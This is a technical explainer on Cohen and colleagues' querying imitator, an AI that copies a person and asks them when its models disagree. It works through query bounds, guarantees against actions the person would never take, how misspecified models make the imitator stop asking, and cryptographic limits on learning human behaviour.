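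The last two theorems also assume fairness, which means that the environment and the person may react to an action but not to whether the imitator or the person chose it. This assumption would fail if authors wrote more carelessly once they knew that a program reviewed most of their reports, or if a supervisor became stricter when the program rarely asked.

The proof of the second theorem tracks the inverse of the true policy's weight, which does not rise on average when the person chooses an action. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.001, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most 10%.

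This theorem provides the most useful safety guarantee. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to an action the person would never take is zero, so the imitator never takes it. The chance that the imitator ever takes such an action is at most α/w. With w = 1/1024 and α a thousandth of w, this is 0.1%, whereas the bound for the ordinary Bayes mixture allows about seven such actions.

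The guarantee is much weaker for actions that the person takes rarely than for actions they never take. Solving the inequality behind the fifth theorem shows that its bound is below 1 only if p is smaller than e^(−(t²·C)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, an event over 100 steps would need a probability below 10^(−158,000) to meet this condition.

The proof also gives a more practical limit. Each step makes an event at most 1 + θ times as likely, so if the query probabilities over some period always add up to at most 3, no event becomes more than e³ ≈ 20 times as likely while E holds. An operator could keep the total within 3 by handing all decisions back to the person before it goes over.

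### Why the bound uses cubes

Cohen and colleagues start with a simpler problem in which the person makes every choice and the program only predicts:

1. Average the n most probable policies by weight. The squared errors of this average add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation. With w = 0.01, that is 603, compared with 4.6 for the full Bayes mixture.
2. Averaging the top n policies instead of the top n − 1 adds only the policy at rank n. If both averages are accurate and that policy has at least a share α of the weight, it must be fairly accurate too. Its squared errors add up to at most (24/w + 12)/α².
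3. The top set has at most 1/α policies, which contributes another factor of 1/α. Converting their errors into the probability left over after taking the minimum for each action contributes the factor |A|. The sum of θ² would therefore be at most C if the program saw every choice.
4. The imitator sees the person's choice only when it asks, which it does with probability θ. The bound then applies to θ·θ² = θ³.

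A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many questions. For example, if θ at step t is t^(−0.4), the cubes add up to about 5.6, but the imitator asks about 6,600 questions in the first million steps and never stops asking.

The expected number of questions in T steps is the expected sum of θ. The cube of an average is never more than the average of the cubes, so

(expected questions/T)³ ≤ C/T, which gives expected questions ≤ C^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

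The imitator can ask at most T questions in T steps, so this bound adds no information until T exceeds C. T must reach 1,000·C before the bound guarantees that the imitator asks at no more than 10% of steps.

The exponent 2/3 may be close to the best possible for this imitator. Suppose two policies start with equal weights and differ by d in the probability of sending back a report. While both are in the top set, the imitator asks with probability d. Each answer gives evidence proportional to d², so ruling out the wrong policy takes on the order of 1/d² answers, and collecting them takes on the order of 1/d³ steps.

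For example, suppose the true probability is 0.20 and α is 0.001. Ruling out a policy that predicts 0.50 takes roughly 36 questions over 120 steps, while ruling out one that predicts 0.21 takes roughly 23,000 questions over 2.3 million steps. Over T steps, the gap between the predicted and true probabilities that requires the most questions is therefore around T^(−1/3), and it leads to about T^(2/3) questions. But the sum of θ³ is only about 2 or 3 in both examples, so the constant C seems extremely loose.

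### Two worked cases

The paper's toy example shows how loose it can be. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and specifies restaurants for three clients. Each restaurant either has or lacks four features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible policies. There are 17 actions, one for each of the 16 combinations of features and one for doing nothing.

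Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^(−14). With equal prior weights, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most about five in a billion, but C is about 2.2×10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run. There is a real choice to make only when a client needs a restaurant, which happens at three steps in eight, and the imitator asked at about 4% of those steps. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly don't follow their preferences, and none did.

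The imitator was still very cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one client, the most probable policy gave a particular combination of features a probability of 0.22, while policies in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator therefore used the lowest value, 0.11, and assigned the leftover probability to asking the human.

We can roughly reproduce the number of questions by counting bits of evidence. A wrong policy has to lose about 46.5 bits relative to the true one before its weight falls to 10^(−14). If a feature's true probability is 1/3, each answer gives an average of a third of a bit of evidence against a policy that assigns it 2/3. Reaching 46.5 bits therefore takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The measured number is probably higher because the imitator has to settle several features for each client. By this count, making α ten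 times smaller would add only about 30 questions, although it multiplies C by 1,000.

The bound is hardly more useful for a much smaller problem. With 2 actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, C is about 4.8×10¹². A supervisor who made 100 decisions a day would take about 130 million years to make that many. Even after 10¹⁵ decisions, the bound would allow the imitator to ask about 17% of the time.

The choice of α makes this worse for complex people. To keep the chance of losing the true policy fixed, α has to shrink in proportion to w, so C grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Each extra bit in the description of the person's policy then multiplies C by 16. If the description took ten million bits, C would have about 12 million digits. The operator also has to estimate w without knowing the true policy, and Cohen and colleagues concede they have no general method for doing so.

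They suggest reducing the problem by asking the person at every step for a while, then using the posterior weights as the new prior. If this raised the true policy's weight to 0.9, then with two actions and α = 0.09, C would be only about 106,000. The bound doesn't include the questions asked during this initial period. The period may be short if many policies make clearly different predictions, but it could be very long if most policies behave almost identically at first.

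### Which mixtures could run the scheme?

The scheme needs a class of policies in which the true policy has positive prior weight, and it needs the separate predictions of the most probable policies. The answer below is an analysis of these requirements, not a published result.

Cohen and colleagues suggest using the class of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each additional bit of length. The time limit makes the imitator computable but not practical. To find the top set, it may have to run every program whose length is at most the sum of the leading program's length, that program's log loss on the person's answers, and log₂(1/α). If these are 50, 72 and 60 bits, it may have to run up to about 10⁵⁵ programs.

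A finite list of trained models is much easier to use. The models already make separate predictions, so finding the lowest prediction takes hardly more computation than averaging them. But one of the models would have to match the person exactly.

A neural network trained to copy a Bayes mixture outputs only the average of the models' predictions, which isn't enough to decide when to ask the human. An average of 0.5 may mean that every model predicts 0.5, in which case the imitator should act, or that half of them predict 0 and the other half predict 1, in which case it should ask.

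Context tree weighting (CTW) has the same problem, since it gets its speed from never computing the trees' predictions separately. Its class is also too large, because the probability at each leaf can take any value between 0 and 1. Any exact set of probabilities therefore has a prior weight of zero, which makes C infinite.

Treating each tree with its Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimates as a single model, and using the algorithm that lists the k most probable trees, would hide uncertainty about the leaf probabilities. Suppose one tree has nearly all the weight and the current situation leads to a leaf with no data. The KT estimate there is 1/2, and no other tree in the top set gives a different prediction, so the imitator chooses at random when it should ask the human.

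A better option is to limit the leaf probabilities to a grid, such as 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. The class is then finite, and for yes-or-no decisions the CTW recursion could find the lowest probabilities as follows:

1. Pick one of the contexts that match the recent symbols and one of the 19 grid values. Assume that this context is a leaf with that value.
2. Fill in the rest of the tree with the most probable choices, using the version of the recursion that keeps the larger term at each node.
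3. Divide the weight of the resulting policy by the total weight, which the ordinary recursion provides. If the result exceeds α, the grid value is plausible.
4. Repeat this for every matching context and grid value, then use the lowest and highest plausible values to decide whether to ask.

With a depth of 20, this requires 21·19 = 399 checks per decision. The method keeps every policy whose posterior weight is above α, which is a slightly stricter condition than the original one. The guarantees should carry over if the method also always keeps the most probable policy. This is because the proof that the true policy stays in the top set shows that that policy's weight stays above α.

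The supervisor's tree has three leaves, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all on the grid. Its prior weight is 1/(32·19³), or about one in 219,000. With α a thousand times smaller, C is about 10³², but counting evidence as in the toy example suggests around 9,000 questions. Most of them would be needed to distinguish neighboring grid values, such as 0.30 and 0.35. A coarser grid would need fewer questions but would be less likely to contain the supervisor's true probabilities, and the theorems don't cover a person outside the class.

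### How much could a better bound help?

A better proof might reduce C enormously, but for some classes any safe imitator must ask many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of report and the supervisor approves all but one. Each kind arrives once, and the 1,000 possible policies have equal weights. Until the imitator finds the exception, every report it approves without asking might be the one the supervisor would reject. So it has to ask about most of the reports that arrive before the exception, about 500 on average. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, so each extra bit of description can double it.

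*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for an easier task. The learner only has to predict the person's most likely answer, and it may ask the person for an answer at any step. The paper constructs a class of √T models for which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions in T steps can have a regret of at least √T. For a million steps, the class has 1,000 models and the threshold is 1,000 questions.

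Their own algorithm asks few questions when the class is less difficult and the person is decisive. It fits a model to the answers so far and calculates how much any other model that also fits them could differ on the current question. It asks if this difference could change which answer is most likely. The margin is the gap between the person's two most likely answers. If it always exceeds ε and the class has N models, the number of questions is at most of the order of

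(eluder dimension)·(ln N)/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer can still be a surprise after all the earlier ones. It is at most N − 1 and is proportional to the number of features for linear models.

This bound hardly depends on the number of steps, so it is far better than C^(1/3)·T^(2/3), but it doesn't help us imitate the supervisor who sends back one report in five. The margin there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the learner would soon stop asking and approve every report. If the supervisor instead decides by a coin toss, the margin is zero and the bound allows the learner to ask every time. Cohen and colleagues' imitator stops asking here once its plausible policies agree that the probability is 1/2.

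Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to imitation in environments that restart after a fixed number of steps. They show that if the person's answers are noisy, the number of samples needed to learn from recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Asking questions during the episode avoids this. Small margins count against their learner only in situations the person would have reached by acting without noise.

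Restarts also help when the person is nearly deterministic. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Judah and others that, for episodes of H steps and an error rate of ε, reduces the number of answers needed from the order of H³/ε to the order of H·ln(H³/ε). With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the number falls from 100 million to about 1,800.

### Results without restarts or prior weights

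More recent work removes the prior weights from the bound while still allowing irreversible mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian methods because posterior weights are hard to compute in complex environments. The paper first proves that, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, a program that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause one in the worst case.

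Their proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and the mentor's answer in one region gives no information about the others. A program that asks too few questions has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long period the risks add up to near certainty. This doesn't contradict the query bound of Cohen and colleagues, which assumes that the true policy's prior weight is fixed. Here the number of regions grows with T, so that weight would have to shrink.

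Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their program follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If n numbers describe each situation, it asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions in T steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

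Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). They also prove that the program eventually earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even though it starts with no knowledge of the environment and never gets a restart. The table shows the number of questions in a million steps, without the constant factors:

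| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

The factor C^(1/3) is about 17,000 even in the small case with two actions and w = 0.01, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. The newer bounds replace this factor with ones that depend on the range of situations and on a measure of how many different patterns of behavior the class of policies can express. That measure must be finite, and the class must contain the mentor's policy, which is again a form of realizability. The mentor must also choose the same action every time the same situation occurs, so neither bound covers a supervisor who sends back one report in five at random.

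## What happens when no model in the class matches the human?

The querying imitator's guarantees do not apply when no model in its class fits the person exactly. A Bayes mixture still predicts almost as well as the best model it contains. But its predictions may never approach the person's probabilities, and it may put nearly all its weight on a wrong model. An imitator that uses these weights to decide when to ask questions can stop asking too early.

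### What still holds

The regret bound of log₂(1/w(ν)) bits against any model ν still holds, because it never needed realizability. To compare the mixture with the person, subtract the loss of a predictor that knows the person's probabilities, average over the sequences the person might produce, and divide by their length n:

average excess loss per symbol ≤ (KL divergence from the person to ν)/n + log₂(1/w(ν))/n.

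The last term shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so in the long run the mixture loses at most as many extra bits per symbol as the nearest model, the one with the lowest KL divergence per symbol.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews another justification for Bayes' rule, one that doesn't require any model to be true. The posterior weights minimize the weighted average of the models' total log losses plus the KL divergence from the new weights to the prior weights. They are a reasonable compromise between the data and the prior if log loss is the right measure of fit, but the nearest model may still be far from the person.

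### A person between two models

Suppose a person chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability every time. The class contains only two models, which assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to a 1, and both start with weight 1/2.

A 1 is four times as likely under the 0.8 model as under the 0.2 model, and a 0 is a quarter as likely. Each choice therefore moves the log odds between the models by 2 bits, up or down with equal probability, so the log odds follow a random walk that never settles. After 10,000 choices, they are typically about 200 bits from where they started.

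Each model loses 0.32 bits when the person makes the choice it favors and 2.32 bits otherwise, for an average of 1.32. A predictor that knew the person's probabilities would lose 1 bit, so each model loses an extra 0.32 bits per choice on average. The mixture does hardly better, losing on average about 3,140 bits more over 10,000 choices than it would if it always predicted 1/2.

The mixture's predictions are almost always close to 0.2 or 0.8, so they don't converge to 1/2 either. Their squared errors add up to roughly 1,750 over 10,000 choices. If one of the two models had been true, the expected total would have been at most 0.69.

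A model can also have nearly all the weight without being accurate. After 10,000 choices, there is a 96% chance that one of the two wrong models has more than 99.9% of the weight. By then, the larger weight will have switched from one model to the other about 40 times on average, and it will keep switching forever, usually after longer and longer waits. An imitator that sampled from the mixture would choose 1 about 80% of the time for a long stretch, then about 20% of the time for another.

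### Where the weight goes

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior weight ends up within a set that may contain several models. The weights need not converge within that set, and in the example they don't. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the weight concentrates near the models with the lowest KL divergence from the true source. These conditions limit the size of the class and require enough prior weight near those models.

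A slight preference breaks the tie. If the person chooses 1 with probability 0.51, the odds drift toward the 0.8 model by an average of 0.04 bits per choice. After 100,000 choices, its lead averages 4,000 bits, and an imitator that samples from the mixture chooses 1 about 80% of the time. Jewson points out that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't correct misspecification. When a model is misspecified, the posterior's ranges for its parameters also contain even the best available value less often than they should.

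Certainty about a wrong model isn't always harmful. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) discusses an agent who believes that a fair coin favors either heads or tails, and who considers every degree of bias possible. According to a theorem the paper cites, the posterior probability of a bias toward heads behaves in the long run like a random number between 0 and 1. The agent therefore has a 20% chance of giving one of the two false hypotheses more than 90% of the weight. But the estimated probability of heads still approaches 1/2, because the agent, unlike the two-model mixture, allows for tiny biases.

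Log loss also determines which model counts as nearest. Suppose one model reproduces the supervisor perfectly, except that it gives zero probability to calling the police, which the supervisor does once in 10,000 reports. The first such call reduces the model's weight to zero, and a model that predicts 1/2 for every routine decision may then get most of the weight. Jewson attributes this sensitivity to log loss growing without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero.

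### The querying imitator stops asking

The querying imitator acts only as its plausible models allow and asks the human when they disagree. The following calculation applies Cohen and colleagues' definitions to the two-model example, with α = 0.001. It isn't one of their published results.

1. At first, both models are in the top set. Each action has a lowest probability of 0.2, so the imitator chooses 0 with probability 0.2, chooses 1 with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.6.
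2. Each answer moves the odds by 2 bits. A model leaves the top set when its share of the weight falls below 0.001, which happens once one answer has come up five more times than the other and the odds reach 1024 to 1.
3. A random walk with equal steps takes 25 steps on average to get five away from its start. The imitator therefore asks about 25 questions over about 42 steps.
4. With only one model left in the top set, the lowest probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never asks again. Since it learns only from answers, its weights never change again either, and it acts with the wrong bias forever.

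While the imitator is unsure, its overall behavior is exactly right, because each action has a total probability of 0.2 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.5. Its behavior starts to go wrong when it becomes confident.

A smaller α only delays this. With α = 10^(−14), the value Cohen and colleagues used in their travel agency example, the imitator would ask about 576 questions over 960 steps before it stopped.

The safety guarantee fails too. Ten 1s in a row have a probability of about 0.1% if the person makes the choices, but about 11% if the imitator makes them after settling on the 0.8 model. Similarly, if every plausible model assigns a probability of at least 1% to an action the person would never take, the imitator takes that action at least 1% of the time.

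Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the class contains only an approximate match for the human. They consider it plausible that if certain bad events are rare under the best approximation in the class, they will also be rare under the imitator. The example is consistent with this, since a run of ten 1s isn't rare under the 0.8 model. But to rely on this, the operator would have to know how the best approximation behaves in dangerous situations.

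An operator could detect the problem here by having the imitator keep asking the person at 5% of steps. After another 2,000 steps, it would have about 100 more answers, about half of them 1s. If the 0.8 model were true, the chance of getting 50 or fewer 1s would be less than one in ten billion. This check works because the same situation keeps recurring. It would take far more questions if the person's choices depended on details that rarely recur, and it wouldn't identify which model to add.

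### When luck beats the best model

In the two-model example, the weight at least goes to models that are as good as any in the class. With infinitely many models, it can go to much worse ones. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this for rules that predict a yes-or-no label. Their construction works as follows for a supervisor's decisions:

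1. One good rule is wrong about 20% of the reports. Every other rule in an infinite list is wrong about 35%. On the 70% of reports that are hard, these bad rules guess at random, independently of each other. On the rest, they are always right.
2. Each rule becomes a model by assuming that it errs at some fixed but unknown rate. None of these models is true, because the other rules' answers also carry information about the decision.
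3. After 1,000 reports, about 700 have been hard. With about 2⁷⁰⁰ bad rules to choose from, one of them has probably guessed all 700 correctly. If the prior weight of the k-th rule is about 1/k, this lucky rule starts about 700 bits behind but then loses almost nothing.
4. The good rule loses about 0.72 bits per report because of its errors, or 722 bits in total. The lucky rule is therefore ahead by about 22 bits, or odds of four million to one, ignoring smaller terms.

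The lucky rule will get about half of the next hard reports wrong. But by then some other bad rule further down the list has a perfect record, so more data never help. In the worst case, the best rule is wrong 20% of the time and Bayes is wrong almost 36% of the time.

The regret bound does limit the mixture's errors. Every wrong guess adds at least one bit to its log loss, so if the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the mixture's average error rate can't stay above 29%. Grünwald and Langford also note that the failure doesn't occur if the class is finite or otherwise simple enough. A finite list of trained models therefore avoids it, given enough data.

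A similar problem can arise in ordinary statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which the outcome was pure noise around zero, except that about half of the points were exactly zero. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best model was the simplest, which always predicts an average of zero, but Bayesian inference favored increasingly complicated models as the data grew. Surprisingly, the points without noise caused the trouble, and Bayesian inference performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform. They say further study is needed to find out whether this happens with real data.

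In such cases, the mixture can have a lower log loss than the best single model while making worse predictions by another measure, such as squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. This is somewhat reassuring about an imitator that samples from the whole mixture. But the querying imitator uses its top models separately. With α = 0.001 and odds of four million to one, its top set would contain lucky rules and leave out the good one.

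### Learning more slowly

The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate η from 1, its value in ordinary Bayes, so that each model's log loss counts for less. In the example with lucky rules, η = 0.4 reduces the good rule's 722 bits to 289. The lucky rule's 700 bits come from its prior weight and count in full, so the good rule ends up with far more posterior weight.

η is hard to choose because the best value depends on the unknown source. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, a method that learns η from the data. In one of their simulations it set η to about 0.4. It predicted much better than ordinary Bayes when the models were wrong, and hardly worse when they were right. Using ordinary Bayes to infer η as one more unknown did not lower it nearly enough.

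A lower rate also raises the regret bound, by a factor of 2.5 for η = 0.4. Jewson adds that a single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about all of a model's parameters at once.

In the two-model example, a fixed lower rate only slows the random walk. With η = 0.4, the querying imitator asks about 169 questions instead of 25 before making the same mistake.

A different kind of caution does work there, which is to move the weights only part of the way toward the Bayesian update, by a smaller fraction each time, such as 1/n at step n. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) prove that the predictions then converge to the best fixed average of the models, rather than the best single model. The best average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, the correct probability.

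This happens because the weights are pulled toward the middle. If the 0.8 model has a weight of 0.9, Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.97 after a 1 and lower it to 0.69 after a 0. The average is 0.83, so many small steps bring the weight back down. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which poorly describes a person whose choices depend on the past.

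This method wouldn't fix the querying imitator by itself. Both models would stay in the top set with weights near 1/2, so the imitator would keep querying the person at 60% of steps forever. That is safer than acting with the wrong bias, but it saves the person little work. If the average of the two models were added to the class, ordinary Bayes would find the right answer and the imitator would stop querying.

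### Errors that grow with the length of the sequence

Training a neural network on log loss also favors the model with the lowest KL divergence, which can be a bad choice for generating long sequences. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how the resulting error depends on the horizon H, the number of actions in a sequence. Their learner receives n complete sequences from the demonstrator, chooses a policy from a class and then generates sequences.

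The error is the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's distribution over sequences and the learned policy's. For each possible sequence, one takes the square roots of its probabilities under the two distributions and squares their difference. The distance is the sum of these squares over all sequences. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if no sequence is possible under both.

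When the class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy, training on log loss can select a policy with an error on the order of ε²·H, up to a constant limit, even though the best policy in the class has an error of only ε². Here H is the horizon, the number of actions in each sequence. If the class does contain the demonstrator's policy, the error bound doesn't depend on H. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 training sequences, the error is at most 0.0023 with 99% probability, whether each sequence has ten actions or a million.

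A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the supervisor's records contains 1,000 decisions. One record in 1,000 begins with an amnesty announcement, and the supervisor then approves every report. In all other records, the supervisor approves each report with probability 1/2. Model A always gives approval a probability of 1/2. Model B predicts the decisions in amnesty records perfectly but gives approval a probability of 0.518 in all other records.

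Model A loses 1,000 extra bits on a record with an amnesty and none on other records, which averages 1 bit per record. Model B loses an average of 0.93 bits per record, so with enough data, training on log loss selects B, and a Bayes mixture would put its weight on B too. But A behaves exactly like the supervisor in 999 records out of 1,000, and in those records B approves an average of 18 reports too many. The squared Hellinger distance from the supervisor is 0.002 for A and about 0.30 for B.

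Rohatgi and colleagues compare several methods by how much larger the learned policy's error can be than that of the best policy in the class. In the table, W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for an action can exceed a policy's.

| Method | Error relative to the best policy, ignoring constants | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H·log W, divided by the permitted probability of failure | practical |
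| Log loss with cross-validation | H·log W | slightly more than log loss |
| ρ-estimator | constant | impractical for large classes |
| Learning K actions at a time, with two possible actions | H/K | rises steeply with K |

The ρ-estimator compares each policy with every other policy on whole sequences and chooses the one that does best in its worst comparison. Each sequence can count for at most a fixed amount, so a disastrous prediction in one record can't outweigh 999 good ones. Given enough data, the estimator would choose A in the example.

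If W is unbounded, log loss may not achieve any finite factor. Rohatgi and colleagues can remove the dependence on W when the demonstrator supplies its probability for each action. A large language model can supply these probabilities to a smaller model that learns from it, but a human supervisor can't.

In some cases, methods that learn each action's distribution in turn provably can't avoid multiplying the best policy's error by a factor on the order of H, even with unlimited data. But the best policy's error in those cases is only 2^(−H). With H = 100, a hundred times this error is still less than 10^(−28), so the theorem doesn't show that this factor causes noticeable harm.

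Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for models that compute each action's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, even if the algorithm considers whole sequences. They don't rule out a factor such as √H. Learning K actions at a time reduces the factor from about 1,000 to about 100 when H = 1,000 and K = 10, but the data and time it needs grow exponentially with K.

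All of these learners learn from finished records. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a learner that can question the demonstrator while it acts could do better, although their barrier for learning one action at a time already applies to some such learners.

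## Does cryptography rule out learning a human's distribution efficiently?

Even if some model in the class matches the person exactly, finding it may take too much computation. If secure encryption is possible, no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can learn to predict every source that a fast program can generate, however much data it has. This doesn't show that people are infeasible to predict.

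### Sampling, evaluating and predicting

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and many other cryptographic tools exist if and only if one-way functions do (Liu and Pass, 2020, *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers have many candidates, some of which rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

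Let f be a one-way function that gives every n-bit input a different n-bit output. A source picks y at random, computes x = f(y), and prints x followed by y. The second half of its output is therefore the inverse of f at x.

Sampling from this source is easy, because anyone can pick y first and then compute x = f(y). Evaluating the probability of a complete output is also easy, since it is 2^(−n) if f(y) = x and 0 otherwise. But predicting the output symbol by symbol is infeasible, because once x has appeared, only one y can follow, and finding it requires inverting f.

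The predictor's log loss on y must therefore be large. If the loss is L bits, someone who draws y bit by bit from the predictor's probabilities has a 2⁻ᴸ chance of getting the right one. With a loss of 20 bits, about a million draws would be enough to find y, since each draw is easy to check. If inverting f takes 2⁸⁰ draws, the loss has to be about 80 bits. The predictor incurs this loss on every new pair, whereas the total regret of Solomonoff's M on this source stays below a fixed limit.

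Accurate prediction makes the other two tasks easy. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of successive symbols gives the probability of a string, and drawing each symbol in turn from the predictions gives a sample. An imitator that takes over partway through a person's record needs to predict, because it has to continue a history it didn't generate.

A distribution can also be easy to sample from when its probabilities are infeasible to compute. A pseudorandom generator might expand a random 100-bit seed into 200 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length are possible outputs, and the rest have probability zero. Anyone who could compute these probabilities efficiently could therefore tell the generator's output from coin flips.

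In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues defined two goals for a learner that sees independent samples from a distribution: producing a generator, which draws new samples from nearly the same distribution, or an evaluator, which computes approximate probabilities. They gave an example in which learning a generator is feasible but learning an evaluator is not. Moni Naor showed in 1996 that the reverse is also possible. For example, suppose each sample is a random message with its only valid signature. Anyone with the public key can check signatures and so evaluate the probability of any message and signature, but only the holder of the private key can sign new messages.

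### Why no efficient learner can handle a secret key

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from those of a random function. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

Suppose the supervisor who reviews reports decides each one by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key, approving it if the answer is 0 and sending it back if the answer is 1. An argument from *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* shows that no efficient learner can produce a generator for all such supervisors:

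1. Assume that a learner can do it. Given enough random reports with their decisions, it outputs a program that draws new pairs of reports and decisions with nearly the right distribution.
2. Take a black box that contains either the keyed function or a truly random function. Ask it about many random reports and give the answers to the learner.
3. Draw one pair from the learner's program. If the report is new, ask the box about it and compare the two decisions.
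4. If the box contains the keyed function, the decisions almost always match. If it contains a random function, its answer on a new report is a fresh coin flip, so they match only half the time.
5. Repeating the test reveals what is in the box, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Nearly the same argument rules out a learner that only predicts new decisions slightly better than chance, such as 51% of the time.

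The data contain enough information to identify the key. After 150 reports, the chance that any wrong key fits all the decisions is about one in four million. A Bayes mixture over all keys would lose at most 128 bits in total, but it would have to average 3.4×10³⁸ models.

An imitator would still fail if it could ask the supervisor about any report it chose, because a pseudorandom function stays secure even when the learner chooses the inputs. Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator avoids this problem only because their theorems don't limit its computing time.

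*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* ranks five general learning tasks, from predicting any efficiently generated sequence down to doing slightly better than guessing on average over both rules and inputs. An efficient method for any of the five would mean that one-way functions don't exist.

### Universal extrapolation

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved a general connection between prediction and one-way functions. Extrapolating a randomized program means taking the beginning of its output and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities. Universal extrapolation means doing this for every program that runs in polynomial time. Liu and Pass report that universal extrapolation is feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

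The inverse-function example shows why one-way functions prevent efficient learning. For the other direction, the program can be treated as a function from its coin flips to the beginning of its output. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can find coin flips that lead to the observed beginning, choosing almost evenly among all that do. Running the program on those coin flips then produces a continuation. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, note that Impagliazzo proved in 1992 that one can efficiently approximate the probability of an output if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

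In universal extrapolation, the algorithm is given the program's code, but that isn't enough to make extrapolation feasible. Similarly, a complete account of how someone's brain works might not make it feasible to infer the brain's current state from a record of their choices.

Liu and Pass prove a related equivalence for compression. The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given polynomial number of steps. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm fails to compute this number for a noticeable share of strings. The proof has two parts:

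- Consider the function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, and returns ℓ together with the program's output. To find a shortest program for a string, one can try to invert this function for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first success. If no function is one-way, this works for nearly all strings.
- The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short, fast program, consisting of the generator and its seed. A random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed the complexity of strings could therefore tell them apart. Since the algorithm might make its few errors on exactly the generator's outputs, Liu and Pass construct a generator whose outputs are too varied for this.

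The complexity of most strings is easy to estimate. For at least 99.9% of 1,000-bit strings, an estimate of 1,000 is accurate to within about 10 bits. It is hard to recognize the few strings with a hidden pattern, and only such patterns let a predictor do better than guessing.

### Solomonoff prediction with a time limit

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima asked in 2023 what a learner could achieve without one-way functions if it didn't know the source's program. The natural approach is a time-limited version of M, which runs a randomly chosen program for a fixed number of steps and keeps only outputs that agree with the record. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, the time this takes grows exponentially with the record's computational depth:

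depth = log loss of the time-limited version of M − Kolmogorov complexity.

A string of 1,000 coin flips has almost no depth, because even slow programs can't describe it in much less than 1,000 bits. A string of 1,000 zeros also has almost no depth, because a short program prints it quickly. But suppose a 50-bit program prints a 1,000-bit string only after an astronomically long time, and the shortest fast program just lists the string's bits. The string's depth is then about 950, and the computing time contains a factor of around 2⁹⁵⁰.

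A fast program that contains the secret key can reproduce the supervisor's decisions, so they have almost no depth. They are infeasible to learn only because finding the key takes too long. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient learner could find the key or something equivalent.

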